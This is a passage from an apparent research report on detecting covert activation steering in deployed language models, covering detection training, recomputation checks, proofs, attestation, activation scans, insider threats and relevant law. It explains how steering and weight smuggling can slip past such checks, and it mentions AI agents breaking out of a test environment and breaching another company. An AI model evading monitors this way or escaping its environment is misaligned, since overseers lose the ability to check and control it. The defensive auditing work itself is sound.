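The trained detectors' performance depended on the vector's direction as well as its length, as the formula does. The team built new vectors for the same purpose by other methods and scaled them to the same length. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as its training vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more. It detected 64% at a similarity of 0.7 and at most 9% below 0.3.

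The detector had therefore learned to recognize a family of directions, so its failure to flag a vector from outside that family is not evidence that no steering occurred. The test concepts were also mostly plain words or styles, such as "telescope", "justice" and legal language. A covert operator might care more about shifting a preference between two products, and good results on concepts like "telescope" are weak evidence that a model would detect that.

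### What detection training costs

Training for detection damaged other abilities. Gemma's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on the MMLU exam and from 82.8% to 13.0% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. When the team applied the fine-tuning at half strength, the mathematics score recovered to 78.1%, but detection dropped to 43%. The Qwen models lost less.

The trained models were also easier to steer. In a test with 150 factual questions, the team steered five models toward a particular wrong answer. After detection training, the rate at which Gemma gave that answer rose from 14.1% to 39.6%, and the rates for the other four models rose by 4 to 14 percentage points. At high steering strengths, untrained models often produced nonsense. The trained ones stayed fluent but disproportionately gave the wrong answer that the vector favoured, which would be harder for a user to spot.

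Without any steering, one of the Qwen models complied with 23% of harmful requests after detection training, up from 1% before. The researchers think the fine-tuning itself weakened the model's safety training. They also suggest that the part of the computation that produces the report does not feed into the part that chooses the answer, so a model can report the steering correctly and still follow it.

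### When the change is visible in the text

Users rarely ask a model whether someone has tampered with it, so an unprompted warning would be more useful. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models give one when the evidence is visible in their own output. The experiment changed the output text and left the activations alone. Whenever a model wrote "the" in an answer to a factual question, the software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. The benchmark ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models, which had about 2 to 72 billion parameters.

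Three other language models judged the answers. Fewer than 0.1% of answers stated that a word had been substituted, and the highest rate for any model was 1.3%. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of answers noted that a word was out of place, and 62% to 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. In all 19 models, the model assigned lower probabilities to the text that followed a swap than to the text of a clean answer.

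When the models did comment on the odd word, they tended to give made-up but harmless explanations. Gemma 3 27B explained "scarf" as an attempt to be playful, and a Qwen model attributed its odd word to a typo in the user's question.

Cetoli used models small enough to run on one GPU and did not turn on the reasoning modes that some of them offer, so larger models or models with reasoning turned on might do better. But weak steering would give them much less evidence than a stray word like "scarf".

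### What a user could learn by asking

Topic-gated steering will probably stay off if a user opens a new conversation and asks only whether someone is altering the model's activations, in which case the model would be right to answer no. Asking in the middle of a conversation on the suspected topic is better, because the steering may turn on again or the earlier steered text may have left a trace, as in *Latent Introspection*.

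Asking repeatedly helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 20% chance of detecting the steering each time, asking in ten fresh conversations would reveal it 89% of the time. But Lindsey found that the model failed to notice some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, so repeated questions about one vector would tend to fail together, and below the threshold they might all fail.

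The operator can also use a filter to replace the model's answer, or train the model further to deny steering. *Steering Awareness* found that correct detection fell to 70% when the system prompt suggested a different concept from the one injected. Steering may also affect the report unintentionally, because the vector acts on the same residual stream that produces the report. For example, a push toward a reassuring tone could plausibly make a denial more likely.

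For users to get reliable reports of steering, the service would have to run a model trained to detect it, and a company that secretly steers its own model has little reason to train it that way. Such training makes more sense when one company builds the model and another hosts it. The builder could train open weights to detect steering before releasing them, so that the model could report steering by the host. The host could still filter the reports or serve a different copy, and the training would leave honest users with a less capable model that is easier to steer.

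False alarms would be a problem even then, as they are for a gate on a rare topic. If a service steered 1% of its answers, and the detector flagged 95% of those and 5% of the rest, about five in six alarms would be false. An auditor could use the alarms to choose topics for matched-pair tests, which do not rely on the model's account of itself. Someone with access to the servers could read the activations directly.

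## What inspection inside the company can establish

An inspector with access to the company's servers can often tell why a service departs from its published weights, which an auditor cannot tell from outputs alone. The inspector can read the company's records, or run the declared model again and compare the results. Because these checks compare what is running with what the company approved, they can expose an insider who steers the model without permission, but not steering that the company itself ordered.

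### Where steering leaves a record

Steering changes neither the weights file nor the prompt logs, so an inspector has to look elsewhere.

| Where to look | What steering leaves there | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Serving code and installed packages | A hook, a wrapped layer, or a package such as EasySteer or vLLM-Lens | Whether anyone switched it on |
| Configuration files and request fields | The layer, the strength α and the location of the vector | What the vector does |
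| Stored vectors | A small file of numbers | Its purpose, and the strength someone used |
| Deployment approvals | Who proposed the change, who agreed, and the stated reason | Any change that bypassed the process |
| Response-time logs | A slowdown of a few percent | Whether steering or something else caused it |
| Activation logs | The altered activations | What they would have been without steering |
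| Tests run on the live service | A score that differs from the same weights offline | Which part of the service caused the difference |

Configuration files can be out of date because an operator can overwrite a steering vector in GPU memory without restarting the server, so the inspector should also read the values held by the running process.

Most companies probably have no activation logs for ordinary traffic. According to Yu and colleagues, serving systems such as vLLM normally record hardware use, errors and system operations, but not the model's internal state. Their tool records activations from vLLM and slows it by 0.4% to 6.8% on offline batches and about 6% on live traffic. That slowdown is noticeable for a large service, but a company could record only a sample of requests.

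An inspector inside the company has a big advantage over an outsider in testing the live service, because the inspector can run the same tests on the unsteered weights using identical hardware. If the scores differ, something between the weights and the user is responsible. The test questions still have to trigger the steering, and the company's logs help with this because they contain requests from real customers.

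### Running logged requests again

In recomputation, an inspector reruns past requests on a clean copy of the model and checks whether the results match what users received. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a system of this kind to catch a compromised server that hides stolen weights inside ordinary replies. Applied to steering, the procedure would be:

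1. Record each prompt and reply, along with the model version, the software version and the random seed.
2. Draw a random sample of these records and load the declared weights on a separate, trusted server.
3. Feed each prompt and its reply through the model together, which gives the log probabilities and activations at every token.
4. Score how far they differ from what the live service produced, and average the scores over many tokens.
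5. Investigate the samples whose average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

The inspector can process the finished reply instead of generating it again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that processing finished text is typically three to five times as fast as generating it, so rechecking 1% of a service's traffic would add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to its computation.

Their method, Token-DiFR, uses the random seed. To choose a token, vLLM gives every candidate a score ℓ, adds a random number g multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the highest total. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the same random numbers. If t* is the token the user received and t̂ is the one the inspector's copy would have picked, the difference is

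δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

When the tokens match, δ is 0. Otherwise it measures how clearly the inspector's copy preferred a different token.

In the toy model, "lovely" and "adequate" had equal scores, and steering at α = 0.1 raised the score of "lovely" by 0.4. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the random numbers favour "adequate" by 0.3. The steered service picks "lovely" by a margin of 0.1, the inspector's copy picks "adequate", and δ is 0.3. A mismatch happens whenever the random numbers favour "adequate" by less than 0.4, which is about 10% of the time. If ordinary numerical noise caused mismatches in 2% of such choices, about 55 choices would give an 80% chance of detecting the steering. An auditor who only counted words needed roughly 200 choices, even knowing the normal rate exactly.

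### How much difference to tolerate

Honest reruns don't match perfectly. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the GPU, the software and the number of requests in the batch. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. To set the threshold, they pooled honest runs from different GPUs and parallel set-ups.

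Tests of Token-DiFR used about a million tokens from each of nine configurations of three models. At false-alarm rates of up to 1%, the method distinguished 4-bit quantisation from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a smaller change, storing the keys and values in 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest model, the method could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the inspector's hardware and software matched the provider's, but not when the honest runs came from mixed hardware.

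Activations give more evidence per token, because they differ even when the chosen word is the same. The team's second method, Activation-DiFR, has the server compress each activation vector into a few numbers with a random projection. The inspector does the same and measures the distance between the two sets of numbers. This method detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) stores a different fingerprint. Once every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest values in the last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. Rounding affects large values less, so they make a steadier fingerprint. The inspector recomputes the layer and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Honest runs across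 several GPUs and attention implementations produced at most 28 mismatches, while secretly altered system prompts produced at least 67. In these tests, the method raised no false alarms and detected every change of model, prompt or precision.

TOPLOC did worse against tampering designed by another team. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) tested it on cases that included random noise injected into the model and edited prompts, designed partly to get past a check that reads only the last layer. TOPLOC detected 82.59% of the cases. Their own method, which commits the server to its activations at every layer and then checks selected layers, detected 96.02%. It added 0.97% to the time a 13-billion-parameter Llama model took to answer, and the checker needed no GPU.

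| Method | What the inspector compares | Changes tested | Tested on steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Tokens, using the same random seed | Quantisation, temperature, wrong seed, sampling bugs | No |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations | Quantisation | No |
| TOPLOC | The largest values in the last layer | Other models, altered prompts, numerical precision | No |
| TensorCommitments | Activations at selected layers | Injected noise, altered prompts | No |

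### What recomputation would show about steering

None of these teams tested steering, but recomputation is well suited to detecting it. Suppose the service saved its full activations just after the steered layer. For one token, the inspector's copy computes (2, 2, 5), and the service recorded (2.3, 1.9, 5). The difference is (0.3, −0.1, 0), which is 0.1 times the warm-tone vector. Averaging such differences over many tokens would cancel much of the rounding noise, so the inspector could recover the vector as well as detect that something was added.

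Weak steering could still be indistinguishable from ordinary numerical differences if the two set-ups differ. In the toy example, steering shifts the activation vector by 5.5% of its length. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a major GPU library update alone can change a model's hidden states by 1% to 5%.

Cankaya's main result is that unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU type, software versions, numerical format, parallel set-up and batch size were all the same. The exceptions were certain routines for integer-quantised models, which add partial results in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions are fixed while a service is running, so a company would mainly have to log the batch size at each step. The inspector then doesn't have to allow for small numerical differences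 and can treat any unexplained difference as a finding. Cankaya lists unreported changes to the serving software among the threats this would address.

A rerun can detect gated steering only on requests that opened the gate, because the others were never steered. TOPLOC's tests included a system prompt that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when users asked about health, which resembles topic-gated steering. But the added prompt text changed the activations in every conversation, whether or not health came up, whereas a closed CAST gate leaves them unchanged.

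The inspector therefore needs a sample that includes steered requests. If the gate opens on 1% of traffic, about 300 random requests give a 95% chance of including at least one. At the 0.03% rate of the hidden Fable 5 safeguard, the inspector needs about 10,000, as many as an outsider would need to trigger it. An untargeted test of outputs requires far larger samples because it can't compare each request with its own correct result, as a rerun can. With a 1% false-alarm rate per request, though, 10,000 reruns would produce about 100 false alarms and include only about three steered requests. Bit-exact reruns would remove most of the false alarms.

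The trusted server must also run clean software. If the inspector installs the company's usual serving package and the steering is part of it, the rerun will steer the model in the same way and its results will match the original ones.

### Proof without the weights

Recomputation requires the weights, which a company is unlikely to give to outsiders. A cryptographic proof lets someone without the weights check that a reply came from a particular model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to specific weights without revealing them, and then proves that a reply was computed with those weights.

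Proofs have become feasible for large models, though not for every request. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run on Llama-2-70B in which proving a single inference took about 13.9 hours and checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor. The method split the computation into 163 chunks and proved five of them. If steering affected only one chunk, each proof would have about a 3% chance of covering that chunk. A 96% chance of catching the steering would take about 100 proofs, or 58 days of machine time.

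*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the company prove only a random sample of its replies. The auditor sends requests like any other user and demands proofs after the replies arrive, so the company cannot know in advance which replies it will have to justify. The company proves how far its replies are from what the claimed model would produce, rather than proving every calculation exactly. The auditor then looks for a systematic difference across many requests. This needs no special hardware, but the company must agree to take part, and steering behind a gate that rarely opens remains hard to detect.

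### Secure hardware and its limit

Remote attestation checks the server's software instead of the model's answers. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100 GPUs, can run programs in a protected mode that shields their memory from the machine's administrator. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. A remote party then compares this hash with the hash of the expected software.

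This would help a company that lets another firm host its model. A host that added a steering package to the protected software would change its hash, and the company could refuse to send the weights to that server. The company has to trust the chip maker and trust that the host cannot defeat the protection with physical access to the machine.

Attestation proves which code ran, but not what the code does. If the approved code includes a steering feature, the hash will match whether or not someone is using it. This could happen with vLLM-Lens, which accepts vectors as fields in each request. Someone still has to read the code, confirm that the hash came from it, and check that every input that can change the model's activations is either covered by the hash or recorded elsewhere.

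### Scanning the model's activations

An inspector could also look for changes in the model's internal representations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents AMS, a scanner that looks for removed or weakened safety training. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. One pair consists of a question about building an explosive device and a question about building a birdhouse.

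The scanner uses contrastive extraction to find a direction that separates the two groups of prompts, then measures the distance between the groups along it, in units of their normal spread. The model passes if this distance is above 3.5. If it is below 2, the scanner reports that the safety training is missing. A second test compares the direction with one stored from the original model. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

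When Messenger set the thresholds without using the model being judged, the first test classified 10 of 14 models correctly. Two of the four errors were models that passed although they complied with nearly every harmful request. The second test caught one, a modified Gemma model, but both tests missed the other, an "uncensored" version of Llama whose internal separation looked normal although it complied 97% of the time.

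AMS is a scanner for finding changed weights. Messenger says it could catch insiders who alter deployed weights, but excludes attacks that leave the weights unchanged, which would include run-time steering.

Running the same scan through the live service would not reveal ordinary steering at the steered layer, because steering adds αv to the activations of both groups and subtracting one average from the other cancels it. Later layers might respond differently to the two groups, but nobody has measured by how much.

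Gated steering could be more visible. If the two groups differ by (4, 0), and a gate that opens only on harmful prompts adds (0, 4) to their activations, the difference becomes (4, 4). Its cosine similarity with the original is 0.71, below AMS's limit of 0.8, so the model would fail the scan. But a gate that opens only on questions about a rival's products would stay closed for every prompt in the test, so the scan would miss it.

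### The lone insider

An insider acting alone has to get the change onto the servers, keep it out of the approval process and avoid any later comparison. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers related threats, including an employee who plants a hidden behaviour in training data and then removes the evidence, and a provider that manipulates replies directly. Steering is easier to find by recomputation than a behaviour planted in training, because a rerun of the declared weights reproduces the planted behaviour but not the steering.

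The checks work only if the insider does not control them. A company can have one team run the live servers and another keep the request logs and the trusted copy of the model. Rinberg and colleagues' design also separates the verification server from the live ones, so the live servers can stay fast while the verifier uses simpler, more secure software.

The logs should also contain the text that users received. Karvonen and colleagues point out that activation fingerprints alone can show that a text and a set of activations are consistent with each other, but not that the model chose the text in the normal way. Token-DiFR checks how the text was chosen. Rinberg and colleagues used it, with a variant for another sampling method, to limit hidden messages in replies from Qwen3-30B. They calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to smuggle out weights, which would slow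 the theft by a factor of at least 200. The false-alarm rate is 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in its list of results, a large difference for a company checking millions of replies. The team measured smuggled data, not steering, but both produce tokens the declared model would not have chosen.

The more requests a company reruns, the sooner it would find an insider. Suppose the service answers a million requests a day, and an insider steers 0.03% of them. Rerunning 1% of all requests would cover about three steered ones each day. If the comparison detected half of those, the company would have about a 78% chance of catching at least one on the first day and would almost certainly catch one within a week.

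### The company that steers its own model

If a company steers its own model deliberately, its engineers can find the vector in minutes, because someone approved it and recorded its location. The approval may describe the vector in general terms, for example as a safeguard or a quality adjustment, and the trusted copy may include it as part of the normal service. Internal review then confirms that the change was authorised, but users and regulators don't learn of it from that review, and the reviewers report to the people who made the decision.

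To rule out steering, an outside auditor with a contract that allows testing would also need to run the declared weights on clean software, choose requests from the live logs, and see the server configuration and the running processes. Goyal and colleagues describe a recent investigation with far less access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Such terms might suit an inquiry into a single incident, but they would not let an auditor look for steering that nobody had yet reported.

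Auditors don't always need complete access. In Goyal and colleagues' third experiment, auditors tried to detect lies by four language models with about 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single hidden layer was crucial, while more queries and a larger detector helped modestly. The experiment didn't test whether auditors could detect steering, but it suggests that a company could usefully share a compressed record of one layer without giving away its weights.

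Companies disclose much less than an outside auditor would need. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI developers on 29 questions about how they document their models, and the developers averaged 44% of the available points. Only two of the nine flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Of the seven with both a chatbot and an API, none discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses. Anthropic came closest to linking its safety tests to the model it serves, by naming the exact version it tested.

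The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version it serves by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Building steering into a version would change its hash, but sending a steering vector with a request might not. Users also could not use the hash to detect steering that was present from the first version.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to the components around a model. Their list includes system prompts, classifiers, routing and the amount of computation allowed for an answer, but not steering vectors. A rule that copied the list could leave steering vectors out, although the general category, "deployment-layer components", seems broad enough to include them.

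### What the law requires

No major AI law names activation steering. Whether a legal duty applies depends mostly on what the steering does and what the company has told people about it.

The EU's AI Act has several relevant provisions:

- Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Steering that pushed people toward a dangerous medical choice could meet this test, but a slight preference for one brand of shoes probably would not.
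- Article 50 requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. It does not require them to explain how they have adjusted its answers.
- Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give firms that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Hidden steering that makes the model worse at a task is hard to reconcile with this. The duty protects those firms and the regulator, not ordinary users.

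Some duties apply again when a company changes a model substantially. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the European Commission's guidance gives an indicative threshold for such changes based on computing power, and deals mainly with fine-tuning. Preparing a steering vector can take only minutes on one GPU, so steering would fall below such a threshold however much it changed the model's answers.

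Consumer law may reach further. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers by hiding the commercial purpose of a practice when it isn't apparent from the context, if this is likely to affect what they buy. An undisclosed payment to steer recommendations toward a product would fit that description well. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the Commission treats a misleading omission as deceptive if it matters to consumers' choices. A company would be at legal risk if it promised neutral advice and secretly steered it, but would be harder to pursue if it had promised nothing or had disclosed the policy in a long system card, as Anthropic did.

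California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version, and forbids them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that its incident-reporting duty is narrow, covering mainly death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Reportable incidents include the unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. An insider's steering could fall outside that definition because it leaves the weights unchanged.

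The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation by sending code or commands, and it defines damage as any impairment to the integrity of a system or its data. An insider who secretly installs a steering hook in a live service plausibly commits this crime. Engineers who install one on company instructions would not, because they have authorisation.

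The clearest gap in these laws is therefore the case where a company applies a weak, undisclosed bias to its own general-purpose chatbot, without payment from a third party, a false promise or serious harm. None of the laws clearly requires the company to tell its users. A slight tilt toward one political view could be such a case.
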